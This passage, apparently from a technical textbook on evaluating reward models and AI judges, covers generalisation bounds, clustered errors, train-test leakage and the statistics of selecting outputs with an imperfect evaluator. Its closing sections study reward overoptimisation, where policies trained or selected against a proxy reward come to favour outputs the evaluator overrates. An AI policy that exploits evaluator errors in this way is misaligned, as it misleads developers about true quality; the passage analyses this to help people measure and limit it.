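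This is a reasonable defence of the theorems. They prove that a network can have far more weights than training examples and still generalise, provided its weights are small enough. But they don't show that trained networks generalise because their weights are small. If that were the reason, norm-based bounds should at least fall when the generalisation gap falls, but in the experiments with larger training sets, the bounds rose as the gap fell.

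### Bounds from description length

A different kind of bound charges a model for the length of its description. The union bound divides the failure probability δ equally among the candidates, but the shares may differ as long as the developer fixes them before seeing the labels and they add up to at most 1. Langford's weather classifier, for example, had a tenth of δ to itself. If P(f) is the share of evaluator f, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

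population error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The developer can choose suitable shares by deciding in advance on a code that writes each evaluator as a string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. An evaluator whose string has C bits can then have the share 2^(−C), because these shares never add up to more than 1. The logarithm ln(1/P(f)) becomes C·ln(2), or about 0.69 *nats* (the unit of the natural logarithm) per bit.

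With a tolerance of 5 points, the bound requires 200 comparisons for every nat. If the description has zero length, the formula is the one-sided Hoeffding bound and gives 600 comparisons at δ = 5%. Writing out an eight-billion-parameter reward model with 16 bits for each weight takes 89 billion nats, so the bound would require 18 trillion comparisons unless the developer finds a much shorter description.

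*PAC-Bayes* bounds shorten the description by leaving some of it open. The developer chooses a distribution P over evaluators before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards. The guarantee covers an evaluator that draws its weights at random from Q:

average population error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. Suppose P is uniform over weights between 0 and 1, and all values between 0.50 and 0.51 work equally well. If Q is uniform over that smaller interval, KL(Q‖P) is ln(100) = 4.6 nats, whereas writing the weight with 16 bits takes 11.1 nats. If Q puts all its probability on one evaluator f, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(f)), and the bound is nearly the same as the bound from a code.

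### Tuned prompts

A prompted judge has a short description because only its prompt depends on the labelled comparisons. The language model adds nothing to the length of that description, provided that its developer did not use those comparisons to build it.

A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 50 × ln(100,000) = 576 nats to encode if every token is equally likely. The bound then requires about 116,000 labelled comparisons for a 5-point gap. This encoding treats a random string of tokens as just as likely as a sensible instruction. A language model can supply a code that makes likely prompts shorter. If it gives each token a probability of about 5%, the prompt takes about 3 nats per token, and the requirement falls to about 30,600 comparisons. Each additional token still adds about 600 comparisons, as many as a held-out test needs to set an upper limit with the same tolerance.

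In 2023, Akinwande and co-authors used a language model in this way for prompts that classify images. Their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error, but their labelled datasets were large. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful bounds from very few labels. In their work, Gemini 2.0 Flash is prompted to judge whether an online comment is hate speech, and an automatic search edits the prompt over 200 steps to minimise the bound.

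The descriptions are shorter when the coding model is first given a sentence saying that a prompt for detecting hate speech follows. For the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", this context reduces the description length from 39.6 to 26.9 nats, which lowers the number of labels needed at a 5-point tolerance by about 2,500.

The best bound came from the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes 17.4 nats to encode. Its error was 13.1% on 160 labelled comments and 11.2% on the test comments. The paper reports an upper limit on the error of 46.8% at 90% confidence. This figure appears to be wrong, because the paper's formula includes a factor of 2 in its last term and the reported values match a calculation without it. With the factor, the limit is 61%, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The simpler formula for codes gives 38% with the same prompt and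 data, so an informative bound is still possible.

When the search maximised training accuracy alone, it produced a 30-word prompt with a complexity of 83.3 nats. Its training error, 8.7%, was lower than the short prompt's, but its test error, 14.1%, was higher. The theory would predict this, but one dataset with so few labels can't establish that shorter prompts generalise better.

### Compressed models

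A fine-tuned model needs a long description if training changed all its weights. But the bound depends only on the final description, not on how the model was trained, so a developer can train the model freely and compress it afterwards.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. They used an ordinary method to fine-tune one copy, the teacher, on tasks whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then trained a second copy, the student, to imitate the teacher. The student's changes to the original weights depend on a small set of adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values.

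The number of training tasks ranged from 438,908 for general knowledge to 2,544,390 for database queries. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. In mathematics, with 456,285 tasks, a penalty of 7 to 8 points corresponds to a description of roughly one kilobyte. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, but only the student has a guarantee, so a developer who deploys the more accurate teacher has none. Directly compressing a standard fine-tuning update gave vacuous bounds, even at the lowest possible rank.

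The same theorem would apply to a judge trained on labelled comparisons, with a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label. Zhu and colleagues caution that nobody has achieved the necessary compression for much larger models without losing accuracy.

### Guarantees for the unmodified model

Bazinet and colleagues transfer the guarantee from a simple stand-in to the large model that the developer wants to use. If two classifiers give different answers on a share q of inputs, their error rates differ by at most q. Estimating q requires only unlabelled inputs that neither model trained on. The large model's error rate is therefore at most the bound for the stand-in plus an upper limit on q.

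The table shows the resulting guarantees at 99% confidence for the two image classifiers, whose measured errors were 0.50% and 5.84%.

| How the stand-in gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compressed weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Training on a small subset chosen by an algorithm | 3.9% | 57.1% |

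The lowest bounds come from testing stand-ins on ordinary held-out data. The PAC-Bayes result also relies heavily on this kind of test. For CIFAR-10, the researchers first trained the stand-in on 60 to 70% of the data and computed the bound on the remainder. Further training moved the distribution by only 1.6 nats, so the remainder served almost as a held-out set.

The disagreement method is useful for evaluators because unlabelled comparisons are cheap. Suppose a developer compresses the reward model in the running example to speed it up. The original model's population error is at most 23.9%, based on 1,000 held-out comparisons. If the compressed version chooses differently on 40 of 10,000 new unlabelled comparisons, the disagreement is at most 0.52% at 95% confidence. Adding the two limits bounds the compressed version's error at 24.4%, with a combined failure probability of 10% and no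 new labels. In an experiment with product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the disagreement between two language models and their 4-bit versions at about 2%.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to need no stand-in. They divide the input space into regions and add penalties that depend on how the training examples are spread across those regions. They report informative bounds for 30 image classifiers trained on 1.2 million images, including an upper limit of 30% on the error of a model with a validation error of 20%. When Bazinet and colleagues computed an earlier version of the bound, it gave 86.6% for MNIST and 90.6% for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives an error of 90%.

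Developers also have a reason to doubt the theorem. In the version they can compute, only the training error depends on the trained model. A network that memorises its training examples and is wrong about everything else would therefore get the same low bound as a good network with zero training error. Until other researchers have resolved this contradiction, developers shouldn't rely on the bound.

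### A bound that counts features

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) bound the average number of bits that a language model needs to predict a token. They treat the model as fixed and pass its internal activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds them from a few entries in a dictionary of features. The penalty in the bound depends on the number of possible sets of features from the dictionary.

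For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss was 7.37 bits on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, and the bound was 14.84 bits. Guessing gives 15.62 bits, so the bound is barely informative. The researchers acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound for a fixed model. On the same sequences, that bound would be about 0.07 bits above the measured loss. The researchers defend their own bound as an explanation, because it connects generalisation to the small number of features that a model uses.

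The paper's own figures don't support this well, because GPT-2 Small used nearly all the features in the dictionary (24,399 of 24,576). Most of the penalty comes from an approximation in the proof. Choosing which 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing which 177 to leave out, which takes about 1,050 nats to specify, but the approximation gives about 24,600. An exact count would lower the bound to about 9.3 bits.

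### The same labels in a held-out test

The table compares three of these guarantees with a one-sided Hoeffding bound at the same confidence. The last column shows how many points a held-out test would add to the measured error.

| Guarantee | Data | Distance from the measured result | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt, as reported by Madras and colleagues | 160 labelled comments | 36 points | 8.5 points with 160 fresh labels |
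| Unmodified CIFAR-10 classifier with a PAC-Bayes stand-in, Bazinet and colleagues | about 36,000 labelled and 9,000 unlabelled images | 22 points | 1.6 points if people label the 9,000 |
| Compressed language model, Zhu and colleagues | 438,908 to 2,544,390 tasks | 6 to 11 points | 1.9 points with 4,096 fresh tasks |

Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for the description disappears on labelled data that played no part in choosing the model.

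The gap is smaller for a judge whose prompt includes worked examples taken from the labelled comparisons, because the developer only has to specify which ones were used. Encoding the full text of ten 300-token comparisons would take 9,000 nats at 3 nats per token, which would require 1.8 million labels. *Sample compression* bounds count only the choice of examples and measure the error on the comparisons left out of the prompt.

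Under the version of the bound that Bazinet and colleagues use, a developer can choose any ten of 60,000 comparisons as prompt examples, by any method, as long as the rest of the prompt and the rule for ordering the examples are fixed beforehand. At 95% confidence, the judge's population error is then at most 3.0 percentage points above its error on the other 59,990. With three examples chosen from 1,000 comparisons, this margin is 12 points. If the developer instead chooses the examples from one half of the data and tests the judge on the other half, the margin falls to 5.5 points for 1,000 comparisons and 0.7 points for 60,000.

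## Comparisons that share prompts, responses or annotators

Labelled comparisons are rarely independent, though held-out tests and training-set bounds both treat them as if they were. People usually compare several responses to each prompt, and one annotator may label hundreds of comparisons. Comparisons that share a prompt or an annotator partly repeat the same information, so 2,000 of them may give an estimate no more precise than a few hundred independent ones would. That smaller number is the *effective sample size*.

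### Where the dependence comes from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data from about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt supplied 6 to 36 comparisons.

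*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a reward model overfitted in a single pass when all the comparisons were shuffled into one dataset, because each response appeared in up to eight comparisons. Training on all the comparisons from a prompt together, as one unit, improved accuracy on validation data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging within each prompt stops the prompts with the most responses from dominating the loss. Those prompts can also dominate a test. If half the test prompts have four responses, half have nine, and every pair is compared, the prompts with nine supply 86% of the comparisons.

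Annotators also differ in how reliably they label. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement rates ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. If an unusually careless person labels a tenth of a test set, the evaluator's measured error rises across that whole tenth.

Templates create larger groups of related prompts. A developer who writes 50 templates and fills each with 40 topics has 2,000 different prompts, but an evaluator that handles one template badly may make errors on all 40 prompts built from it.

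### The design effect

As in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, X is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Write σ² for its variance, p(1 − p). Suppose the n comparisons form groups of size m, and the values of X for any two comparisons in the same group have correlation ρ. The total for one group then has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

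If the groups are independent of each other, their variances add up. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the held-out error:

(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The bracketed term is the *design effect*, and the effective sample size is n divided by it. With four comparisons per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so 2,000 comparisons give an effective sample size of about 1,050. With 100 comparisons per annotator and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the effective sample size falls to about 336. The weaker correlation reduces the effective sample size more because the groups are larger.

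These correlations are easy to underestimate. For an evaluator with a 20% error rate, ρ = 0.3 between comparisons that share a prompt means that if it errs on one, it errs on another 44% of the time. For comparisons that share an annotator, ρ = 0.05 puts this figure at only 24%. But it also means that the evaluator's disagreement rate varies between annotators with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and a test with 20 annotators averages over only 20 such rates.

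The effective sample size can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, however many comparisons each group supplies. The 3,300 votes in MT-Bench cover 80 questions. If ρ were 0.3 within a question, they would be equivalent to about 250 independent votes, and more votes on the same questions could not raise that above 267.

If the groups differ in size, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n. Suppose one annotator labels 1,050 of the 2,000 comparisons and 19 others label 50 each. Then m is 575, and at ρ = 0.05 the effective sample size falls from 336 to 67.

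### Estimating the correlation

A developer can estimate ρ, the correlation between an evaluator's errors within a group, from any labelled set with several comparisons per group. If the evaluator's error rate is p, the probability that it errs on both of two comparisons in the same group is p² + ρp(1 − p). An evaluator that errs on 20% of comparisons would err on both in 4% of such pairs if its errors were independent. If it errs on both in 8.8% of pairs, ρ is (0.088 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.3.

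Estimates of the design effect are rough when there are few groups. With 20 annotators who label 100 comparisons each, a measured design effect of 5.95 is compatible with a true value from about 3.4 to 12.7. The 2,000 labelled comparisons could therefore be equivalent to between 160 and 580 independent ones.

Once the labels are collected, a *clustered standard error* gives the margin directly, without requiring a separate estimate of ρ or groups of equal size. To calculate it, the developer subtracts the average error from every X, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language-model tests whose questions come in related groups, and applies it to Anthropic models on three such tests: DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about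 each passage, and MGSM, which gives each mathematics problem in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error, and the last column can be calculated from it.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
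| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

For MGSM, where the groups are equal, the ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. These figures are for models answering questions, and an evaluator's errors may cluster more or less strongly. The range from 1.10 to 3.05 is a good reason to measure ρ rather than borrow it from another dataset.

The same method works for two evaluators tested on the same comparisons, whereas McNemar's test assumes that the comparisons are independent. The developer replaces X with the difference between the two evaluators' results on each comparison. This largely cancels out the effect of prompts that are hard for both evaluators, so the correlation between differences may well be lower. If it is 0.1 and each prompt has four comparisons, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,550 comparisons instead of 1,960. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes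 clustered and paired standard errors from per-item results.

Repeated verdicts from a judge on the same comparison also form a group. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. Ten verdicts on each of 200 comparisons are then as informative as one verdict on each of 500 comparisons, and collecting more verdicts on the same 200 can't raise that number above 600.

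### Grouping by prompt and by annotator at once

A preference dataset usually has groups of comparisons that share a prompt and groups that share an annotator, and these groups overlap. The standard two-way formula adds the squared standard error clustered by prompt to the squared standard error clustered by annotator, then subtracts the term for comparisons that share both, because the first two terms each include it. If no annotator labels the same prompt twice, the subtracted term is the squared ordinary standard error.

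The combined design effect for the 2,000 comparisons is 1.9 + 5.95 − 1 = 6.85, so they give the same precision as about 292 independent comparisons. For an evaluator that is 80% accurate, the 95% margin of error is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if all 2,000 were independent.

Nested groups are simpler. If every prompt comes from one template, clustering by template already accounts for the correlation within prompts.

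### When there are few groups

Clustered standard errors need many groups. With a single group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, because the deviations from the average add up to zero. With five groups of equal size whose averages are normally distributed, a 95% interval contains the true value about 85% of the time. With 20 such groups, it does so about 93% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulation with grouped questions. They drew a true accuracy, then drew an accuracy for each group from a distribution around it. A random parameter, d, controlled the spread and gave a within-group correlation of 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6 over the values they drew. In small datasets, both ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Among the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced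 intervals that contained it as often as they should at every dataset size.

As with independent questions, the Bayesian model had an advantage because it assumed the same distributions that generated the data. Its coverage stayed close to the right level when the researchers varied the distribution of the true accuracies, but they did not vary the distribution of d. The simulated correlations are also much higher than 0.05, so clustering by annotator may do less harm than the simulation suggests.

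Social scientists often use a simpler correction. They multiply the clustered standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of groups, and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. This widens the confidence interval by about 10% with 20 groups and 58% with five.

### Thirty-six pairs from nine responses

How much evidence a ranking of nine responses provides depends on what the developer wants to generalise to. If the developer wants to know how often the evaluator misorders two new responses to the same prompt, the nine responses are the random draws. The ranking gives 36 pairs, but at most four of them can have no responses in common, because four such pairs use eight of the nine responses.

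The average over all 36 pairs is a *U-statistic*, an average of a function over all pairs in a sample. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to it, but with a sample size of 4 instead of 36. Putting the nine responses in a random order and pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives four independent pairs. Averaging their error rate over every possible order gives the error rate over all 36 pairs, and this averaging can't make the exponential bound worse.

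Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, use this argument for rules learned from ranked items. For n items, they compute the Rademacher complexity over n/2 disjoint pairs, rounded down, instead of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. They acknowledge that this basic bound would be the same if the developer used only the disjoint pairs.

The other pairs do help in practice. Each of the 36 shares a response with 14 others, so if two such pairs have correlation r and pairs with no common response are independent, the design effect is 1 + 14r. For independent responses r is never above one half, so the 36 pairs are always equivalent to at least 4.5 independent pairs. At r = 0.2 they are equivalent to 9.5. Clémençon and colleagues use this lower variance to prove bounds that shrink faster when the labels are not too noisy. *Doing well with less! On Sampling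 Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) notes that averaging over all pairs gives the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance, but that large samples have too many pairs to compute them all, so it studies how to sample them.

A developer usually wants to know how the evaluator will do on new prompts, in which case all 36 pairs from one prompt belong to a single group. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 738 prompts for a tolerance of 5 points, however many comparisons each prompt supplies. If the average correlation within a prompt is 0.3, the 36 pairs are worth 3.1 independent comparisons. An annotator who compares one pair for each of four prompts provides four independent comparisons and reads only eight responses. Separate prompts therefore make a better test set, though rankings are an efficient way to collect training data.

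### What replaces n in the bounds

Janson (2004), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, extends the idea of splitting comparisons into independent sets. Draw a point for every comparison and a line between any two that might be dependent. This is a *dependency graph*. Then colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Comparisons of one colour are independent, so Hoeffding's argument works for each colour, and combining the colours gives

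Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²/χ),

where χ is the number of colours. The full theorem also allows fractional colourings, which can lower χ. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, point out that χ is at most one more than the largest number of lines at any point, which is easier to work out.

Nine colours are enough for nine responses to a fixed prompt. Each colour corresponds to a round of a tournament between nine teams, with four matches per round and one team sitting out. Dividing the 36 comparisons by the nine colours gives 4, the same as the U-statistic argument. *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (2013) uses this kind of colouring more generally for pairs that share items.

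The graph records only whether two comparisons might be dependent, so the bound must allow for the strongest possible dependence. If 20 annotators label 100 comparisons each, each annotator's comparisons need 100 different colours. The 2,000 comparisons then count as 20, which gives a tolerance of 30 points at δ = 5%. Using the design effect, the same data count as 292 comparisons, but this requires an estimate of ρ. Zhang and Amini defend the graph approach by arguing that it is often much easier to tell whether two data points are dependent than to measure how strongly.

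The same substitution corrects the training-set bounds. With four comparisons per prompt, replacing n by n/4 in the margin bound for a linear head raises the number of comparisons required from 232,000 to 928,000. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) adapts PAC-Bayes bounds in this way.

Comparisons collected in sequence need another method, because each may depend slightly on all the earlier ones. For example, an annotator who has just read a terrible response may be lenient with the next. *Mixing conditions* are assumptions that this dependence fades as comparisons get further apart, and a mixing coefficient β(a) measures how much remains between comparisons a steps apart. Proofs that use these conditions cut the sequence into blocks of length a and keep every other block, which leaves a gap of length a between the kept blocks. The number of kept blocks, n/(2a), replaces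 n in the bound, and the failure probability δ has to include an allowance for the dependence that remains across the gaps.

| Method | What replaces n | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) | 2,000 comparisons, 100 per annotator, ρ = 0.05: 336 |
| U-statistic | half the number of responses, rounded down | 36 pairs from nine responses: 4 |
| Dependency graph | n/χ | 2,000 comparisons, 100 per annotator: 20 |
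| Mixing | n/(2a) | 2,000 comparisons, blocks of 20: 50 |

Zhang and Amini note that mixing coefficients are usually hard to estimate. A developer can avoid much of the problem by showing comparisons to each annotator in random order, although this doesn't remove differences between annotators. More recent theory relaxes the assumptions further. *Dependency-dependent Bounds for Sums of Dependent Random Variables* (Lampert, Ralaivola and Zimin, 2018) allows arbitrary dependence, and *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) combines dependency graphs with mixing.

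### More people or more labels from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a bound that separates the number of people from the number of comparisons each one labels. They draw J people at random from a population, and each labels m comparisons. For a fixed evaluator whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the measured and population losses differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

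(1/(3J)) · [ g + √( g² + 18gJ·(W/m + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, averaged over people. B is the variance between people's average losses. Increasing m, the number of labels per person, shrinks W/m but leaves B unchanged, so the bound falls to zero only if the number of people grows. W/m + B equals σ²/m multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where σ² is the variance of the loss and ρ = B/σ².

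For an evaluator with a 20% error rate, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 5%, 2,000 labels give a bound of 14.7 points if they come from 20 people, 3.6 points if from 200 and 2.5 points if from 2,000. With 20 people, even unlimited labels would lower the bound only to 14.4 points. Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a newly drawn person.

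They also extend the bound to every evaluator in a class, which makes it looser by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of evaluators needed to approximate the class. In their experiments, each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length. A reward model that adapts to individual users predicted the preferences of 500 unseen raters better when more raters had labelled the training data.

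Recruiting annotators costs money because a developer has to find, screen and train each one. The table shows what it takes to measure an evaluator's accuracy to within 5 percentage points when its true accuracy is 80%. The calculations use the design effect and the normal approximation, again with ρ = 0.05.

| Labels per person | People | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 |
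| 20 | 24 | 480 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 500 | 13 | 6,500 |

Asking each person for five labels instead of one cuts the number of people needed by three quarters and adds only 54 labels to the total. Beyond 20 labels per person, asking for more reduces the number of people only slightly. Twelve people are not enough however many labels each gives, because their effective sample size can't exceed 240.

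These figures matter only if the claim is about people in general. A developer who wants to match the judgement of a particular panel of 15 doctors can treat the panel as fixed. Differences between the doctors then add no sampling error, as long as each doctor labels a random share of the comparisons.

### Leakage between training and test sets

When comparisons in the test set share prompts, responses or annotators, a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Overlap between the training and test sets biases the estimate itself, and collecting more labels with the same overlap doesn't correct that.

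Suppose a developer has four comparisons per prompt and holds out a random 10% of the comparisons. Each held-out comparison shares its prompt with at least one training comparison unless the other three are also held out, which happens about once in a thousand cases. If the evaluator errs on 15% of new comparisons for prompts it has seen and 20% for prompts it hasn't, the measured error rate will be about 15%. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, the margin of error is 2.2 points, so the interval excludes the 20% error rate for new prompts.

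Splitting comparisons from one ranking between the training and test sets leaks even more information. If the training set contains "A beats B" and "B beats C", these imply the held-out label for A against C. A reward model that has memorised scores for the three responses will get that comparison right without having learned anything about quality.

Splitting by prompt prevents both problems, provided near-duplicates stay on the same side of the split. OpenAI's researchers removed InstructGPT prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, then split the data by user ID so that no user's prompts appeared in both training and test data. Splitting by user also keeps one user's variations of a request together. A developer with templated prompts should split by template for the same reason.

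A test that shares annotators with the training data can also overstate how well an evaluator predicts new annotators' preferences. In an experiment reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out annotators and 72.4% for those in the training groups. Testing on the training annotators would therefore have overstated accuracy for new ones by about 3 points, which is more than the sampling margin of a test with 2,000 independent comparisons.

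To check for leakage that the split missed, a developer can sort the held-out comparisons by how similar their prompts are to the nearest training prompt. A much lower error on the most similar comparisons suggests leakage, though common requests may also be easier to judge.

### The order of checks

Suppose the 1,000 held-out comparisons in the running example come from 250 prompts, with four comparisons each, and ten annotators, with 100 each.

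1. Decide what the claim covers. If it is about new prompts and new people, both prompts and annotators count as groups.
2. Look for prompts, templates, users and annotators that also appear in the training data. Fix any overlap first, because no interval corrects for it.
3. Count the groups. At ρ = 0.05, ten annotators can't provide more than 200 effective comparisons.
4. Compute the standard error without groups, by prompt and by annotator. With the correlations used above, these are 1.3, 1.7 and 3.1 points, and the two-way formula gives 3.3.
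5. Allow for the small number of annotators. Student's t with nine degrees of freedom replaces 1.96 with 2.26, so the margin is about 7.5 points. The interval for the population error then runs from 12.5% to 27.5%, whereas the calculation for independent comparisons gives 17.5% to 22.5%.
6. If the interval is too wide, change the design before buying more labels. Forty annotators with 25 comparisons each would bring the margin down to about 4.5 points with the same 1,000 labels.

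## When the evaluator is used on outputs it was not tested on

The error measured on held-out comparisons applies only to the distribution those comparisons came from. Once a developer uses the evaluator to pick answers or train a policy, the outputs come from a different distribution, which the evaluator has helped to shape. Good outputs and overrated outputs both get high scores, so selecting for high scores produces more of each.

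An evaluator's accuracy can differ greatly between distributions. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one reward model to supply the correct labels and trained others to match it. One trained on a public dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the evaluator overrates. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the evaluator ranks 80% of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 64 answers is then about 1.9 standard deviations of true quality above average, but its score is 2.9 above average in the same units. The evaluator overrates this answer by a full standard deviation even though it doesn't overrate answers in general. Selection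 still helps in this case, but it does harm when a few bad outputs get the highest scores.

### Choosing the best of N answers

A developer can limit this harm without knowing how the scores behave. They first define what counts as *seriously overrated*, for example an output that the evaluator approves and a careful reader would reject as dangerous. Let p be the probability that an output from the tested policy is seriously overrated. People estimate p by labelling single outputs instead of comparisons.

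In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. The pick can be seriously overrated only if at least one of the N answers is. If a single answer is seriously overrated with probability p, then by the union bound the pick is seriously overrated with probability at most Np. The answers don't have to be independent, and the bound holds on average over prompts even if a few prompts cause most of the failures.

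To keep the limit at 5% with N = 64, p has to be below 0.05/64 = 0.078%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,830 labelled outputs with no failures, by the zero-failure rule.

| N | Largest p for a 5% limit | Labelled outputs, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25% | 239 |
| 16 | 0.31% | 958 |
| 64 | 0.078% | 3,834 |
| 1,024 | 0.0049% | 61,352 |

If a developer has 1,000 labelled outputs with no failures, p is at most 0.30%. The limit is then 4.8% for the best of 16 answers and 19% for the best of 64.

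### Training a policy against the evaluator

Reinforcement learning can raise an output's probability by far more than a factor of 64. Researchers usually measure the total change by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the old policy to the new one. This divergence, K, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the outputs that the new policy generates. If every output it generates is ten times as probable as before, K is ln(10) ≈ 2.3.

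An inequality that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use for a related purpose turns K into a limit. For any function f of the output,

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + ln(average of e^f under the old policy).

Let f be ln(1/p) for seriously overrated outputs and 0 for all others. If the new policy writes an overrated output with probability q, the left side is q·ln(1/p). On the right, overrated outputs contribute p × (1/p) = 1 to the average of e^f, and the rest contribute 1 − p. The total is below 2, so

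q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

At p = 0.001 and K = 5, the formula gives a limit of 5.69/6.91 = 82%, and an exact calculation gives 80%. A divergence of about 5 is therefore enough to raise the probability of overrated outputs from 0.1% to 80%, an 800-fold increase. The formula is much looser at small divergences. At K = 0.1 it gives 11%, while the exact worst case is 3.7%.

No realistic amount of testing on the old policy makes this limit useful at K = 5, because lowering it to 5% would require p to be below 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰.

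The best-of-N limit is lower because best-of-N can't multiply any output's probability by more than N, whereas K restricts only an average. The divergence of best-of-N is at most ln(N) − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5 for N = 402. At p = 0.001, the chance that at least one of 402 independent answers is overrated is 33%, well below the 82% that the divergence alone allows.

### When the worst case doesn't happen

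Both limits assume that overrated outputs get the highest scores and that the policy finds them. If overrated outputs rank no higher than others, their share of the outputs selected by best-of-N stays at p. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score. It overrates every output but ranks them correctly, so selecting with it does no harm.

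A policy may also fail to find the overrated outputs. In *policy gradient* methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, an output influences training in proportion to its current probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly change the trained policy, assuming a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. The probability threshold falls exponentially with training time, so the theorem offers little reassurance about long training runs. With its other constants set to 1, keeping the change in the policy within 5 percentage points requires an initial probability below 4.5 in a million for one unit of training time, and below 2 in ten billion for two.

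### Reward overoptimisation

*Reward overoptimisation* means that the evaluator's scores keep rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a design that later studies have copied. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

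The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √K,

and α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. A developer who goes to four times the best divergence therefore loses the entire gain.

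Independent, normally distributed errors, as in the example with 64 answers, would reduce the gain but never reverse it. The fall shows that the proxies' errors were worse, and that some poor outputs scored very highly.

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as much data improved the gold score, but going through the same data four times did not. They found no simple formula for the effect of data size.

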